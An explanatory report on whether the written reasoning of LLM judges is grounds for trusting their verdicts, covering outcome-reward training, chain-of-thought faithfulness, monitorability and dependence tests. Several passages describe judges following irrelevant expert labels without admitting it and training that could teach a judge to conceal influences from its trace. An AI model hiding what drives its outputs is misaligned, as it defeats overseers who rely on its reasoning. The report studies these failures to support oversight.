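# Whether the Visible Reasoning of AI Judges Is a Reason to Trust Their Verdicts

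## What a thinking judge is and why its visible reasoning might earn trust

A language-model judge is a large language model that grades text, usually text that another language model wrote. Some judges score a single answer, say from 0 to 10 (pointwise judging). Others read two answers to the same question and pick the better one (pairwise judging). The judge's verdict is the score, label or preferred answer it gives as its final output.

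*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a Meta paper on training judges, describes verdicts being used at every stage of a model's development. On a benchmark, they decide which model ranks higher. During training, they serve as the reward, the number the model is trained to raise, so the model learns the judge's quirks. After training, a judge can pick the best of several candidate answers before a user sees any. Judges also run safety checks. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors that read another model's reasoning and flag suspicious cases, after which the system can block the response, substitute a safer action or send the case for closer review. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) presents a judge that scores reasoning from 0 to 4 for how easily a person can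 follow it, and recommends running it before a model is deployed.

A thinking judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Whitehouse and colleagues write the pairwise case as (x, a, b) → (t, y), where the judge takes an instruction x and two answers a and b, then generates its reasoning t followed by the verdict y. Classical reward models, which score answers for training, output the score without any written reasoning. After training that rewarded correct verdicts, the J1 judges used their reasoning to list criteria, write their own reference answer, recheck each answer and compare the two.

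The extra text improves accuracy. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran three small Qwen 3 models as judges with the thinking mode on and off. Thinking raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points for less than twice the computation. The gain came mostly on difficult comparisons. On the "Chat Hard" part of the RewardBench benchmark, the largest model's accuracy rose from 60% to 79%. The team also changed things that should not matter, such as the order of the answers or a remark about who wrote them, and the verdict stayed the same about 91% of the time with thinking and 85% without. But when the remark named an answer's author as Qwen3, ChatGPT or a "Human Expert", thinking made verdicts on the hard chat comparisons slightly less consistent (84% against 86%). The gap is small and the models have only 4 billion parameters or fewer, but the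 result is a reason not to assume that thinking stops such labels from influencing a judge.

An overseer is the person or model that reads the reasoning to decide whether to accept a verdict. The overseer could benefit from this gain in accuracy without reading the reasoning, but reading it might also give the overseer a reason to accept one verdict and reject another.

### A judge, two answers and the word "expert"

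In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) took pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of questions and lay explanations from Reddit, and added a made-up sentence about authorship to each answer. In one of the two sentences, the author was a human expert in the field. The researchers asked a judge to choose the better answer, considering correctness and clarity, and then asked again with only the two sentences swapped.

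Information of this kind, which should not affect the verdict, is called a cue. The verdict shift is the change in verdicts when only the cue changes. For example, a hypothetical judge that picks the first answer in 60 of 100 pairs when that answer carries the expert label, and in 42 when the other answer carries it, has a verdict shift of 18 points. The acknowledgement rate is how often the judge's text mentions the cue. Marioriyad and colleagues found a verdict shift of 18 points and an acknowledgement rate of zero for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

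The expert label is irrelevant in these experiments because the judge has both answers in full, its instructions are to judge the text, and the experimenters attach the label without regard to who wrote what. If the verdict follows the label from one answer to the other, it is based on the label rather than on the answers. Outside the laboratory the label would matter, since an expert's answer is more likely to be right, and a reader who knew nothing of the subject would be wise to rely on it.

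Claims of expertise also seem to influence judges more than most cues do. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested how judges that inspect the step-by-step record of an agent's work respond to planted claims about what the record contained. The claims affected verdicts most when the prompt attributed them to a domain expert, and least when it attributed them to an earlier language-model judge.

### Three texts that all pass for "the reasoning"

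A judge's visible reasoning can be any of three texts. The trace is the raw chain of thought the judge writes before its final output. The provider's summary is a shortened version of the trace that the company hosting the model releases in its place. The rationale is the set of reasons given with the verdict in the final output.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, place these texts at increasing distance from the model's computation and warn that information can be lost or distorted at each step. A summary may omit the hedging and backtracking that an overseer needs to gauge confidence, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. An explanation meant for users may favour clarity or persuasion over accuracy about the process. In the expert example, the trace might contain the thought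 that a figure in the second answer looks wrong but is probably right because an expert wrote it. The summary might reduce this to a check of the figures in both answers, and in the rationale the judge might praise the second answer for its clarity. An overseer who had only the summary and the rationale would not learn that the expert label had played a part.

The text an overseer gets depends on who hosts the judge. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Thinking*, no setting returns a Claude model's raw chain of thought. A different model writes a summary of it, and the newer Claude models return no thinking text by default. Several of them may also refuse requests to reproduce their internal reasoning in the answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, with raw reasoning hidden and a summary available on request. Open-weight models, which anyone can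 download and run, can expose the raw trace, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers can pass it on from the company's own open models. So a customer who uses a hosted Claude or GPT model as a judge reads a summary at best, while a researcher with an open-weight model reads the trace, and findings about traces do not necessarily apply to what the customer reads.

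The rationale also needs separate treatment because it may be written after the verdict. In the template that Marioriyad and colleagues used, the judge returns its choice and then a brief reason. If the judge fills in the fields in that order, the reason cannot have influenced the choice. Their acknowledgement rates describe rationales of this kind, and there is some evidence that traces would be more informative. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), researchers asked reasoning models follow-up questions, such as whether a hint had mattered to the answer. A monitor improved more when it saw the new traces than when it saw only the new answers. OpenAI calls these results preliminary.

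### Legibility, faithfulness, monitorability

Legibility is how easily a reader can follow the trace. Emmons and colleagues give full marks only to a trace that is easy to follow and entirely in the language of the prompt. Under their definition, a legible trace can still be uninformative about the final output, confused, or mistaken.

A trace is faithful to the extent that it reports what actually produced the verdict. For a step to be faithful, Li and colleagues require that the model's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) encode the step's content and that this encoding help cause the output. Faithfulness is hard to check because, as Emmons and colleagues point out, nobody can yet fully interpret a model's internal computation as a reasoning process, so there is nothing to compare the trace with.

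Monitorability is how well a reader of the trace can predict or detect a specified property of the model's behaviour. In OpenAI's account, it depends on the monitor as well as the model. Li and colleagues add that the reader must beat a baseline on new cases. In one of their experiments, a monitor had to detect when a false expert endorsement had changed a model's answer. It got all 22 cases right, but a rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well, so the trace provided no measurable benefit.

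The expert example shows that a trace can have some of these properties and lack others. Suppose the judge writes in plain English that it compared the answers on accuracy and clarity and chose the second, when in fact the label made the difference. This trace is legible but unfaithful, because it omits the deciding factor. Whether it is monitorable depends on the property being monitored. A reader can predict from it which answer the judge will choose, but can't detect the label's influence. Now suppose the judge writes in Chinese that it chose the second answer because an expert wrote it. An English-speaking overseer can't read this trace, but it includes the true cause, and a monitor that reads Chinese would detect it immediately.

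Emmons and colleagues also score coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. The English trace could get full marks for coverage without mentioning the label, because its remarks on accuracy and clarity may well be enough for a reader to reach the second answer.

### Five premises

The argument for trusting a verdict because its reasoning reads well needs all of the following.

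1. Readability: the overseer can obtain the trace and follow it.
2. Dependence: the verdict depends on what the trace contains.
3. Disclosure: whatever sways the verdict appears in the trace.
4. No trained hiding: training has not taught the judge to keep some influences out of the trace.
5. Recognition: the reader can tell a bad reason from a good one.

If they hold, an overseer who reads the trace and finds no bad reason can infer that no bad reason produced the verdict. Rejecting a verdict requires much less. When a trace shows the judge relying on the expert label, an overseer who can read it and knows the label is irrelevant has enough reason to distrust the verdict, whatever else the trace leaves out. Disclosure becomes essential when the overseer finds no bad reason and wants to trust the verdict because of that.

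Reasoning traces look highly legible when they are available. Emmons and colleagues used a judge model to score traces from five reasoning models and found average legibility above 97% of the maximum, though only on hard problems that the models had solved correctly. With hosted judges, the overseer usually cannot obtain the trace and so cannot read the reasoning, however legible it is.

The best argument that a model's answer depends on its written reasoning comes from how these models work. Nearly all frontier models are Transformers, which pass information upward through a fixed stack of layers for each token (a word or a piece of one). A result from a late layer can reach an early layer again only if the model writes it down as text and reads it back. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently long chain of serial steps must pass through the written reasoning. They add that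 models often think out loud even when they don't need to, a habit the researchers consider less robust. OpenAI also expects traces to contain useful content, because reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in effect searches for chains of thought that help the model reach a highly rewarded answer.

None of this helps much with the expert example. Checking a long proof may require writing out the steps, but a judge can defer to a label in its activations before it has written anything. GPT-4o's verdicts changed with the label even though the template left no room for reasoning before the choice. A verdict can depend on its trace for the difficult part of the comparison and on the label for the rest, so disclosure has to be a separate premise. Korbak and colleagues, who favour monitoring, concede that a trace is an incomplete record and may omit the reasoning that would incriminate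 a model.

The premise about training is needed because overseers cannot directly observe whether the trace discloses everything that sways the verdict. If they knew that it did, the judge's training history would make no difference. Instead, testers try a few cues, find that the trace mentions them, and assume that it will mention others too. That assumption is reasonable if training rewarded only correct verdicts and did not reward or penalise the trace's content. It is much less reasonable if training penalised traces for what they contain, because the trace may then mention the tested cues but omit the penalised ones.

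Recognition is easy to overlook, and Li and colleagues show how it can fail. They gave a jury of three OpenAI models some computer code, another model's analysis of its security, that model's final answer and the reference answer. In one case, the analysis attributed a buffer overflow to null characters inside a text string, claiming that one function would measure the string as too short and others would then copy too much. All of these functions stop at the same null character, so the overflow cannot arise this way. The jury unanimously accepted the analysis, but two human reviewers rejected it. Among the analyses written by three models, human reviewers found 34 incorrect, and the jury marked only 4 of those as incorrect. The overseer will often be a language model itself, and then someone has to ask the same questions about its verdicts.

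### Visible error, omission and concealment

A bad verdict can get past an overseer in three ways. One is a visible error, where the bad reason appears in the judge's reasoning trace. For example, the judge writes that a figure must be right because it came from an expert, and the overseer accepts this. The overseer fails to recognize a mistake that a more competent reader would have caught from the same trace.

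An omission occurs when the label sways the verdict but the trace does not mention it. This can happen even if training never favoured leaving the label out, because an influence can affect the verdict without the judge putting it into words. Omission breaks disclosure, and even a better reader could not detect the influence from the trace alone.

Training can teach a judge to conceal what influences its verdicts. Suppose a developer penalises every trace that mentions authorship, hoping the judge will learn to ignore it. The judge may do so, or it may learn to write about accuracy and clarity while its verdicts still follow the authorship label. In the second case, the premise that training has not taught the judge to hide its reasons is false, and readers can no longer rely on the trace to disclose them.

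Failures of readability and dependence are different. The overseer has no usable trace if readability fails, or has one with no bearing on the verdict if dependence fails. In either case, the verdict may be right or wrong.

In the expert example, an omission and a concealment can produce exactly the same text, a fluent comparison of two answers with no mention of the label. To tell them apart, the overseer has to know how the developer trained the judge.

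## How rewarding correct verdicts shapes a judge's reasoning

Developers usually train a thinking judge with an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the judge's verdict matches a known answer, not on its reasoning. In each round of training, they collect pairs of answers where they know which is better, have the judge write several reasoning traces about each pair, reward the traces that end in the correct verdict, and adjust the model to make similar traces more likely.

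### Two recipes

Pairs of answers in which one is known to be better are hard to collect, because most requests to a chatbot have no answer key. For J1, Whitehouse and colleagues made one answer in each pair worse on purpose. They took 17,000 requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and had a language model distort each request and answer the distorted version. They paired that answer, which is the wrong choice by design, with a good answer to the original request. Another 5,000 pairs use problems from the MATH benchmark, where the wrong choice is a solution that does not reach the known answer.

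The judge writes five reasoning traces for each pair of answers, and each gets a reward of 1 if its verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. The researchers also tried penalizing wrong verdicts and rewarding reasoning placed inside the required tags, but neither clearly helped. Training raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score from 85.4% to 93.3% on RewardBench and from 48.6% to 60.0% on JudgeBench, a set of hard comparisons that a judge must get right with the answers in either order. DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model almost ten times the size, still scored higher on JudgeBench, at 68.9%.

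J1's prompt includes instructions to provide criteria, a detailed comparison and, where helpful, a reference answer. J1 judges are therefore partly following instructions when they do these things, which the researchers present as learned.

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) uses a similar recipe on a larger scale, with about 420,000 pairs, 16 traces per pair, and a reward of +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Some pairs come from questions with checkable answers, where a program sorted correct responses from incorrect ones. For others, GPT-4o supplied the label, so a verdict counted as right if it matched GPT-4o's. The judges started from models already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces.

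As a control, the researchers trained a judge called DirectJudge on the same data to give its verdict without reasoning. At 32 billion parameters, the reasoning judge did much better on RewardBench's reasoning questions (98.3% against 90.9%) but worse on ordinary chat (94.7% against 96.1%) and hard chat comparisons (81.1% against 85.1%). Its overall score was less than a point higher. Jayarao and colleagues found that turning on thinking greatly improved results on hard chat comparisons, but they used off-the-shelf models. A model with enough training in direct judging can apparently do as well or better on such comparisons without writing out any reasoning.

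Training also changed the wording of the traces. The researchers counted keywords in traces from the 32-billion-parameter judge and from the model it started as. Expressions they took as signs of self-checking, such as "wait" and "verify", appeared in 53% of the original model's outputs and 63% of the judge's. Expressions for breaking a problem into parts fell from 17% to 8%. Training did not reward any of these words directly, so their frequency presumably changed because of the verdicts they tended to accompany.

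### One update, worked through

Both recipes use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each trace with the others written about the same pair. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, write out the calculation for a judge that can consult outside sources. Each trace gets a number called its advantage:

advantage = (reward of this trace − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

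Suppose a judge writes eight traces about one pair, and five end in the right verdict. If a right verdict gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the average reward is 5/8 = 0.625 and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375) ≈ 0.484. Each right trace then gets a score of (1 − 0.625) / 0.484 ≈ +0.77, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.625) / 0.484 ≈ −1.29. The update makes the model more likely to write the five right traces and less likely to write the three wrong ones, in proportion to these scores. A cap limits how far one update can go, and many recipes add a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

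Rewards of +1 and −1 give the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0, since dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change of scale. If J1's training standardised rewards in this way, adding a penalty for wrong verdicts should have changed nothing, and the differences of up to six points that Whitehouse and colleagues saw on individual benchmarks give some idea of how much two training runs can differ by chance. When all eight traces are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair. When only one is right, its advantage is about +2.65, so a rare success has a large effect on training.

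Suppose the pair carries made-up authorship labels and the better answer happens to have the expert label. In one of the correct traces, the judge checks the figures in both answers. In another, it argues that the answer must be right because an expert wrote it. In a third, it discusses accuracy and clarity, although the label determined its verdict. All three traces get +0.77. In a fourth, the judge checks every figure carefully but mistakenly names the wrong answer in the last line, and that trace gets −1.29.

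### What the reward leaves open

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, put this in general terms. Their judge writes reasons r and a verdict v about a comparison ξ whose known answer is v*. Its expected outcome reward is

E[1 if v = v*, otherwise 0] = E[π(v* | ξ)]

where π(v* | ξ) is the probability that the judge gives the known answer. The reasons r do not appear on the right-hand side. Two judges that are right equally often earn the same reward, however different their reasons.

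An outcome reward puts no direct optimisation pressure on the trace, so a judge isn't penalised for writing "I am going with the expert". Overseers therefore have little reason to suspect that training taught it to hide the expert's influence. But the reward doesn't encourage the admission either, and experiments are needed to show whether judges trained this way do admit to such influences.

Rewarding correct verdicts still puts indirect pressure on the reasoning, because some ways of reasoning lead to right verdicts more often than others. Which ones do depends on the training pairs. If the expert label is usually on the better answer, deferring to it usually gives the right verdict, and training strengthens the habit. If the labels are random, deferring is no better than guessing, and training should weaken the habit.

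Whitehouse and colleagues used this against a known bias, judges' tendency to favour an answer because of its position. They put both orders of every pair into the same training batch, so that position didn't help the judge find the better answer. In one version they also gave the reward only when the judge was right in both orders. On a large set of comparisons with checkable answers, the 8-billion-parameter judge changed its verdict with the order 36.8% of the time after training on both orders, and 28.7% of the time with the stricter reward. The larger judge, which trained on both orders without the stricter reward, still changed its verdict on about a fifth of the pairs. Training designed against a known bias can therefore reduce it, though much of it remained here, but developers can't design training against a bias that nobody has thought of.

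Even if rewarding correct verdicts worked completely, it would have succeeded only at improving verdicts. A judge could stop favouring the first answer even though its reasoning traces never mentioned position, before or after training.

### The Qwen team's test

An outcome reward permits bad reasons but doesn't necessarily produce them. The most direct evidence that it can is in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), a study led by Alibaba's Qwen team. Wang, Liu and colleagues measured how closely a judge's stated reasons agree with those of human experts, before and after training.

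The human reasons come from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts compare two answers and explain their preference. For 1,000 comparisons, GPT-5 split the explanations into short, separate points, between three and seven for each comparison. The judge has to list its own reasons, most important first, and then give its verdict. Another language model matches the two lists and scores each human reason from 0 to 1 for how fully one of the judge's reasons expresses it. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human reason, so a single broad remark can't earn credit several times over. Rationale consistency is the average share of the human reasons that the judge recovers:

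RC = (1/N) × Σ (S_k / H_k)

Here N is the number of comparisons, H_k is the number of human reasons for comparison k, and S_k is the highest total score of any one-to-one matching of the two lists.

One comparison was between two answers to a request for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The experts preferred answer B and gave four reasons. Answer A left out the product's name, used hashtags and ran over the limit, while B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B. The reasons o3 gave included three of the experts' four (the missing name, the broken limit and B's omission), for a score of 75%. The reasons o3-mini gave were that B described its ads as "Under 100 Characters", used emoji and labelled its options clearly, none of which matched the experts' reasons.

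The pattern held across the benchmark. Among 19 models, o3 and o3-mini were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best models scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency. The scores hardly changed when a different model matched the lists, and the models ranked in roughly the same order on a separate set of 207 creative-writing comparisons with different annotators.

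Wang and colleagues then trained judges from Qwen3 models, with eight samples per comparison, as in the worked example. They trained some judges with the outcome reward alone and others with a combined reward that also depends on the reasons, and kept the rest of the training the same.

| | Before training | Outcome reward only | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 0.2505 | 0.2108 | 0.3718 |
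| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.2385 | 0.1677 | 0.2526 |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing it | 17.76% | 61.97% | 0.05% |

When the judge was trained with the outcome reward alone, the share of the experts' reasons it recovered fell from about a quarter to about a fifth, and its score on creative writing fell by nearly a third. But during training it earned almost the same outcome reward as the judge with the combined reward. It cited concrete evidence, such as the location of an error, less often, and it made vague remarks more often, such as that the code contains a logical error or that one answer is more detailed. It also gave reasons that concerned only style more often.

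Wang and colleagues attribute this to the weak link between careful checking and reward. If a judge can predict the experts' preference from surface features nearly as well as from a close reading, the training update strengthens both habits. They prompted the judge to predict which answer human experts would favour, which may have encouraged it to rely on surface features, because an answer's appearance may help predict the experts' choice even where it has little to do with quality.

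A separate test by Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, suggests the decline isn't inevitable. They measured the share of a judge's correct verdicts whose reasons missed the decisive point of a reference explanation. After outcome-only training, this share rose from 40.0% to 46.9% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on HelpSteer3, and by about nine points on two other benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it hardly changed (45.8% before, 44.6% after). The share was 59.0% for the 32-billion-parameter judge from *Reward Reasoning Model*, which was almost exactly as accurate as the 14-billion-parameter model before training.

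These shares depend heavily on one model's standard for a good reason. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations, merging human reviews for HelpSteer3, and also decided whether each judge's reasons agreed with them. Its own share of misaligned reasons was 5.6%, by far the lowest in the comparison. It may well be an excellent judge, but it was also grading its own reasons against explanations it had written. This problem affects the comparison of one model before and after training less than it affects the ranking of different models.

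### Rewarding the reasons and the verdict together

The combined reward in the Qwen study is a product:

combined reward = reasons reward × outcome reward

The outcome reward is 1 or 0 as before, so a wrong verdict earns nothing however good the reasons. The reasons reward is average precision, a measure from information retrieval that is higher when the reasons that match the experts' come near the top of the judge's list. At each position that holds a match, one takes the share of reasons so far that match, then adds these shares and divides by the number of reasons the experts gave. If the experts gave four reasons, a judge whose first and third reasons match earns (1/1 + 2/3) / 4 ≈ 0.42. If its fourth and fifth reasons match instead, it earns (1/4 + 2/5) / 4 ≈ 0.16.

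If two of the five right traces in the group of eight earn 0.42, the other three earn 0.16, and the three wrong ones earn 0, the advantages become about +1.56, −0.02 and −1.02. Under the outcome reward, all five right traces got +0.77, but now a right verdict with poorly ordered reasons gets almost no encouragement. Training now directly optimises the stated reasons, which carries its own risks. Hu and colleagues apply a similar condition to tool choice, giving their judge extra credit for choosing suitable tools only when its verdict is right.

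The combined reward also improved the verdicts. The 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 70.0% under outcome-only training to 79.1%. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can disregard differences in style, it rose from 83.6% to 86.7%. The 30-billion-parameter model gained 6.3 points on JudgeBench and 2.2 on RM-Bench. The researchers then used the larger judges to train a chat model. On creative-writing prompts, the chat model scored 69.1% when trained with the combined-reward judge and 62.0% when trained with the outcome-only judge. On hard general prompts, the difference was about two points, within the margin of error.

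Better reasons may not explain the better verdicts, because the judge with the combined reward also received more feedback. Its feedback on each training pair drew on several expert criticisms, while the other judge was told only whether its verdict was right. Sun and colleagues offer some evidence that expert reasons aren't essential to the gain. They scored reasons automatically for whether the evidence holds up, whether they address the important differences, and whether they support the verdict. On the same source data, an 8-billion-parameter judge trained with these scores reached 52.0% on JudgeBench, against 48.3% for one trained on verdict correctness alone.

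Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding the reasons without the verdict. This failed because the reward no longer depended on the verdict, and the judge learned to give verdicts that were inconsistent with its own reasoning. They mention this only briefly and give no figures, but it matters to anyone who reads a judge's reasons, because a judge can list the reasons experts would give and still reach a verdict that contradicts them.

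### What agreement with experts can and cannot show

Rationale consistency measures how closely a judge's stated reasons match those of experts. A high score means that the judge named the faults the experts named, which is useful to know because a judge that doesn't mention a broken character limit has probably not checked it. But the score doesn't show what produced the verdict. A judge that followed an expert label could still score 100% by listing all four of the experts' criticisms of the advertisements, while a judge that truthfully reported liking the emoji could score zero despite being more faithful. To find out whether the listed reasons affected the verdict, experimenters would have to change the reasons, or the facts behind them, and see whether the verdict changed too.

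The training prompt in the Qwen study requires the judge to put its reasons and verdict inside a fixed output format and add nothing outside it. The list of reasons is therefore a rationale in this report's terms, and not necessarily the trace. Qwen3 models can write a trace before their final output, and the published scores cover only the list. A judge might compare both answers thoroughly in its trace and then report only the winner's strengths. The rise in one-sided praise therefore doesn't establish Wang and colleagues' inference that the judge often picks a winner first and then praises it. That may be what happens, but a judge that compares first and summarises badly would produce the same list.

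Some of the fall in consistency may come from phrasing. GPT-5 was told to keep only points about problems and errors when it split up the experts' explanations, so a judge that states the same observation as praise for the other answer can lose credit. In one of the study's examples, the experts complained that an answer lacked a section on "Unique Abilities". The judge trained on outcomes alone praised the other answer for including all the required sections, and got no credit. That praise is still less useful to an overseer, because it doesn't say what is missing or where, but the lost credit is weaker evidence that the judge failed to notice the missing section.

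Sun and colleagues object to comparing a judge's reasons with a reference list from experts, and they cite the Qwen method as an example. A reason can be sound even if no expert thought of it, and a judge's list can resemble the experts' while relying on claims that the answers don't support. Their own scoring method avoids the first problem and reduces the second, but the scores still measure whether the reasons justify the verdict, not whether they caused it.

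Wang and colleagues call their finding "deceptive alignment", which they define as a judge predicting the right label for the wrong reasons. They credit the term to Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2019), among others, but in that earlier work it has a much more specific and more alarming meaning: a model with goals of its own understands that it is in training and behaves well so that training will not change those goals. The Qwen study does not test for goals, awareness of training or a plan to behave differently later. The fall in agreement with experts from 0.2505 to 0.2108 could come from cursory summaries, surface cues that predict preferences well, or a change in phrasing, none of which requires an intention to mislead.

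The study's other term, "rationale degeneration", fits the evidence better. It describes stated reasons that become vaguer and more one-sided while the verdicts stay accurate. This makes oversight harder even without any deception. A reader who sees o3-mini cite emoji can recognize a poor reason and discount the verdict, but has very little to check when a judge writes only that the winning answer is more detailed.

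## Whether the verdict depends on the written reasoning

A judge can accurately list an answer's faults after it has already picked the winner. An overseer can still use that list as criticism of the answer, but the list doesn't explain the verdict. The written reasoning is therefore a reason to trust the verdict only if the verdict depends on it.

Dependence can mean that the judge needs the text, so that it would have reached a different verdict without it, or that the text influences the judge, so that different text would have led to a different verdict. Experiments show that text can influence a model that doesn't need it, because models often follow misleading reasoning on questions that they can answer with no reasoning at all.

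### Four tests

Suppose a judge compares two answers about a medicine. It writes ten sentences, noting in the sixth that the second answer gives a wrong dose, and then picks the first answer.

An experimenter can remove the reasoning, either by telling the judge to answer at once or by replacing its ten sentences with a row of dots. If the judge still picks the first answer, it didn't need the sentences to reach that verdict, though it may have used them when it had them. If it switches, the writing probably mattered, but an unfamiliar format can also change a model's verdict.

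Cutting the reasoning short shows roughly when the judge reached its verdict. The experimenter stops the judge after two sentences, then four, then six, and asks for a verdict each time. If the judge switches from the second answer to the first once the sixth sentence is included, it has probably responded to the wrong dose. If it picks the first answer at every cut, the later sentences seem only to elaborate on a verdict it had already reached. The test needs many pairs because, with two answers, a guess at an early cut matches the final verdict about half the time.

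To alter a step, the experimenter rewrites the sixth sentence to say that the dose is correct and lets the judge continue from there. If the judge switches to the second answer, this shows that it follows the text. If it doesn't switch, it may be ignoring its reasoning, or it may have checked the answer again and found that the altered sentence is false. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) points out that a model that can answer an easy question unaided arguably ought to disregard flawed reasoning. Its written reasoning would then be unfaithful even though its answer was right.

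In the last test, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the verdict from the model's activations just before it writes the first word of reasoning. If the probe succeeds, the activations already contain information about the coming verdict. To find out whether the model uses that information, the researchers have to change the activations and see whether the verdict changes too.

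### Judges that may not explain themselves

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, ran the removal test on 13 models. They collected 650 questions with six answers each and had every judge compare each pair of answers in both orders. In the easy set, the six answers come from models of very different ability. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so the differences are slight. They used two prompts, one requesting an explanation before the verdict and one forbidding any explanation. For nine of the 13 judges, the table gives instability on the hard set, which is the share of pairs where a judge's verdicts in the two orders disagree.

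| Judge | With explanation | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.1% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 43.6% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 46.7% | 34.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.2% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 46.4% | 55.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 62.5% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that removing the explanation makes weaker judges much less stable on hard pairs, while some of the best hold steady or improve slightly. But GPT-4o mini, which was among the least stable judges with explanations, improved without them, and Qwen3-30B, which ranked in the middle with them, got much worse. On the easy set, 10 of the 13 judges became less stable without explanations.

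These figures are weaker evidence than they look about whether verdicts depend on the written reasoning. They measure consistency, and a judge that called every pair a tie would be perfectly consistent. They also don't show how many verdicts changed between prompts. A judge could be unstable on a quarter of the pairs under both prompts and still reach different verdicts on many of the rest. The second prompt also forbids only the explanation in the final output. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model and could still write a hidden trace first, so its steady score may only show that it doesn't need a rationale in its final output. Models with no separate thinking stage are more informative, because forbidding the explanation removes all their written reasoning. Two such models, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3-0324, became more consistent under the second prompt.

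The results by subject are mixed. On the easy set, 12 of the 13 judges became less stable on mathematics questions when they couldn't explain their verdicts. GPT-4o mini's instability on these questions rose from 16.4% to 23.9%, although it fell from 15.0% to 11.4% on factual questions. The drop in stability on mathematics would make sense if judges need to write things out to check mathematics. But on the hard set, nine of the 13 became more stable on mathematics. One possible reason is that six answers from the same capable model are often all correct, and a judge that doesn't look for differences calls a tie. The published scores aren't enough to tell whether this explanation is right.

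Jayarao and colleagues provide better evidence from Qwen 3, because they switched off thinking itself and measured accuracy. For the 4-billion-parameter judge, thinking raised accuracy from 77.1% to 96.1% on mathematics and coding comparisons, but only from 95.1% to 96.1% on easy chat. At least 19 of every 100 verdicts on mathematics and code must have changed, while on easy chat the number could be as low as one. Thinking also raised the judge's consistency when the team swapped the order of the answers, from 76.4% to 96.4% on mathematics and code. On easy chat, consistency was 95.3% either way.

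The DirectJudge control in *Reward Reasoning Model* was trained to judge without reasoning, yet it still did worse than its reasoning counterpart on reasoning questions, though not on chat. This result helps answer the possible objection that an off-the-shelf model has had little training in judging without reasoning.

Better accuracy with thinking shows that the writing matters, but the gain could come from the extra computation involved in generating more text rather than from the content of the reasoning. Another experiment by Feng and colleagues comes closer to testing the content. Judges wrote one set of criteria for each question and applied it to every pair of answers, instead of starting afresh for each pair. Instability fell by 16.1%. Part of the inconsistency therefore seems to come from judges adopting different criteria for different pairs, and if so, the criteria they write down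 do affect their verdicts.

### Settled before the verdict

Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, studied judges that check a claim against a set of evidence and decide whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, is conflicting, or is insufficient. Each judge must fill in a reasoning field and then a verdict field. For one judge, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, Xu recorded the probability that the model gave to each possible next word when it began the verdict.

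If the judge were still undecided when it wrote the verdict, more than one verdict would have a noticeable probability. Across 279 responses, the probability of the verdict it gave never fell below 0.99998. The judge chose a side on 57 claims that the benchmark labels "conflicting", and "conflicting" was not among the 20 most likely words for any of them. Xu concludes that the judge had already decided in the prose and that the verdict field merely copies the decision.

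In terms of the four tests, this is a single cut, just before the verdict. It shows that the judge had decided by then, but the decision might have come as late as the last sentence of the reasoning or before the first. The result also comes from one model, and Xu turned off or minimised separate thinking where possible, so the prose is a rationale and not a trace. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the probability of the verdict word as the judge's confidence, because a judge that has just argued for "refuted" will write "refuted" with near certainty, however weak the evidence.

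Xu also had four judges list the evidence on each side and then give a verdict with the list available. On claims labeled "conflicting", GPT-5.6 Terra chose a side 27 times, and in 18 of those cases it had listed evidence for the other side. The same was true in 23 of 33 cases for Claude Sonnet 5, 27 of 58 for gpt-oss-120b, and 13 of 37 for Mistral Small 4. A typical case had two opposing items. Some of these verdicts may be reasonable, since people often choose a side after weighing the evidence. Xu also planned an independent human check of the benchmark's labels but did not complete it. Still, an overseer who saw only the lists often could not have predicted the verdict. Writing the lists did have some effect, since three of the four judges chose sides less often afterward.

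### Answers fixed before the reasoning begins

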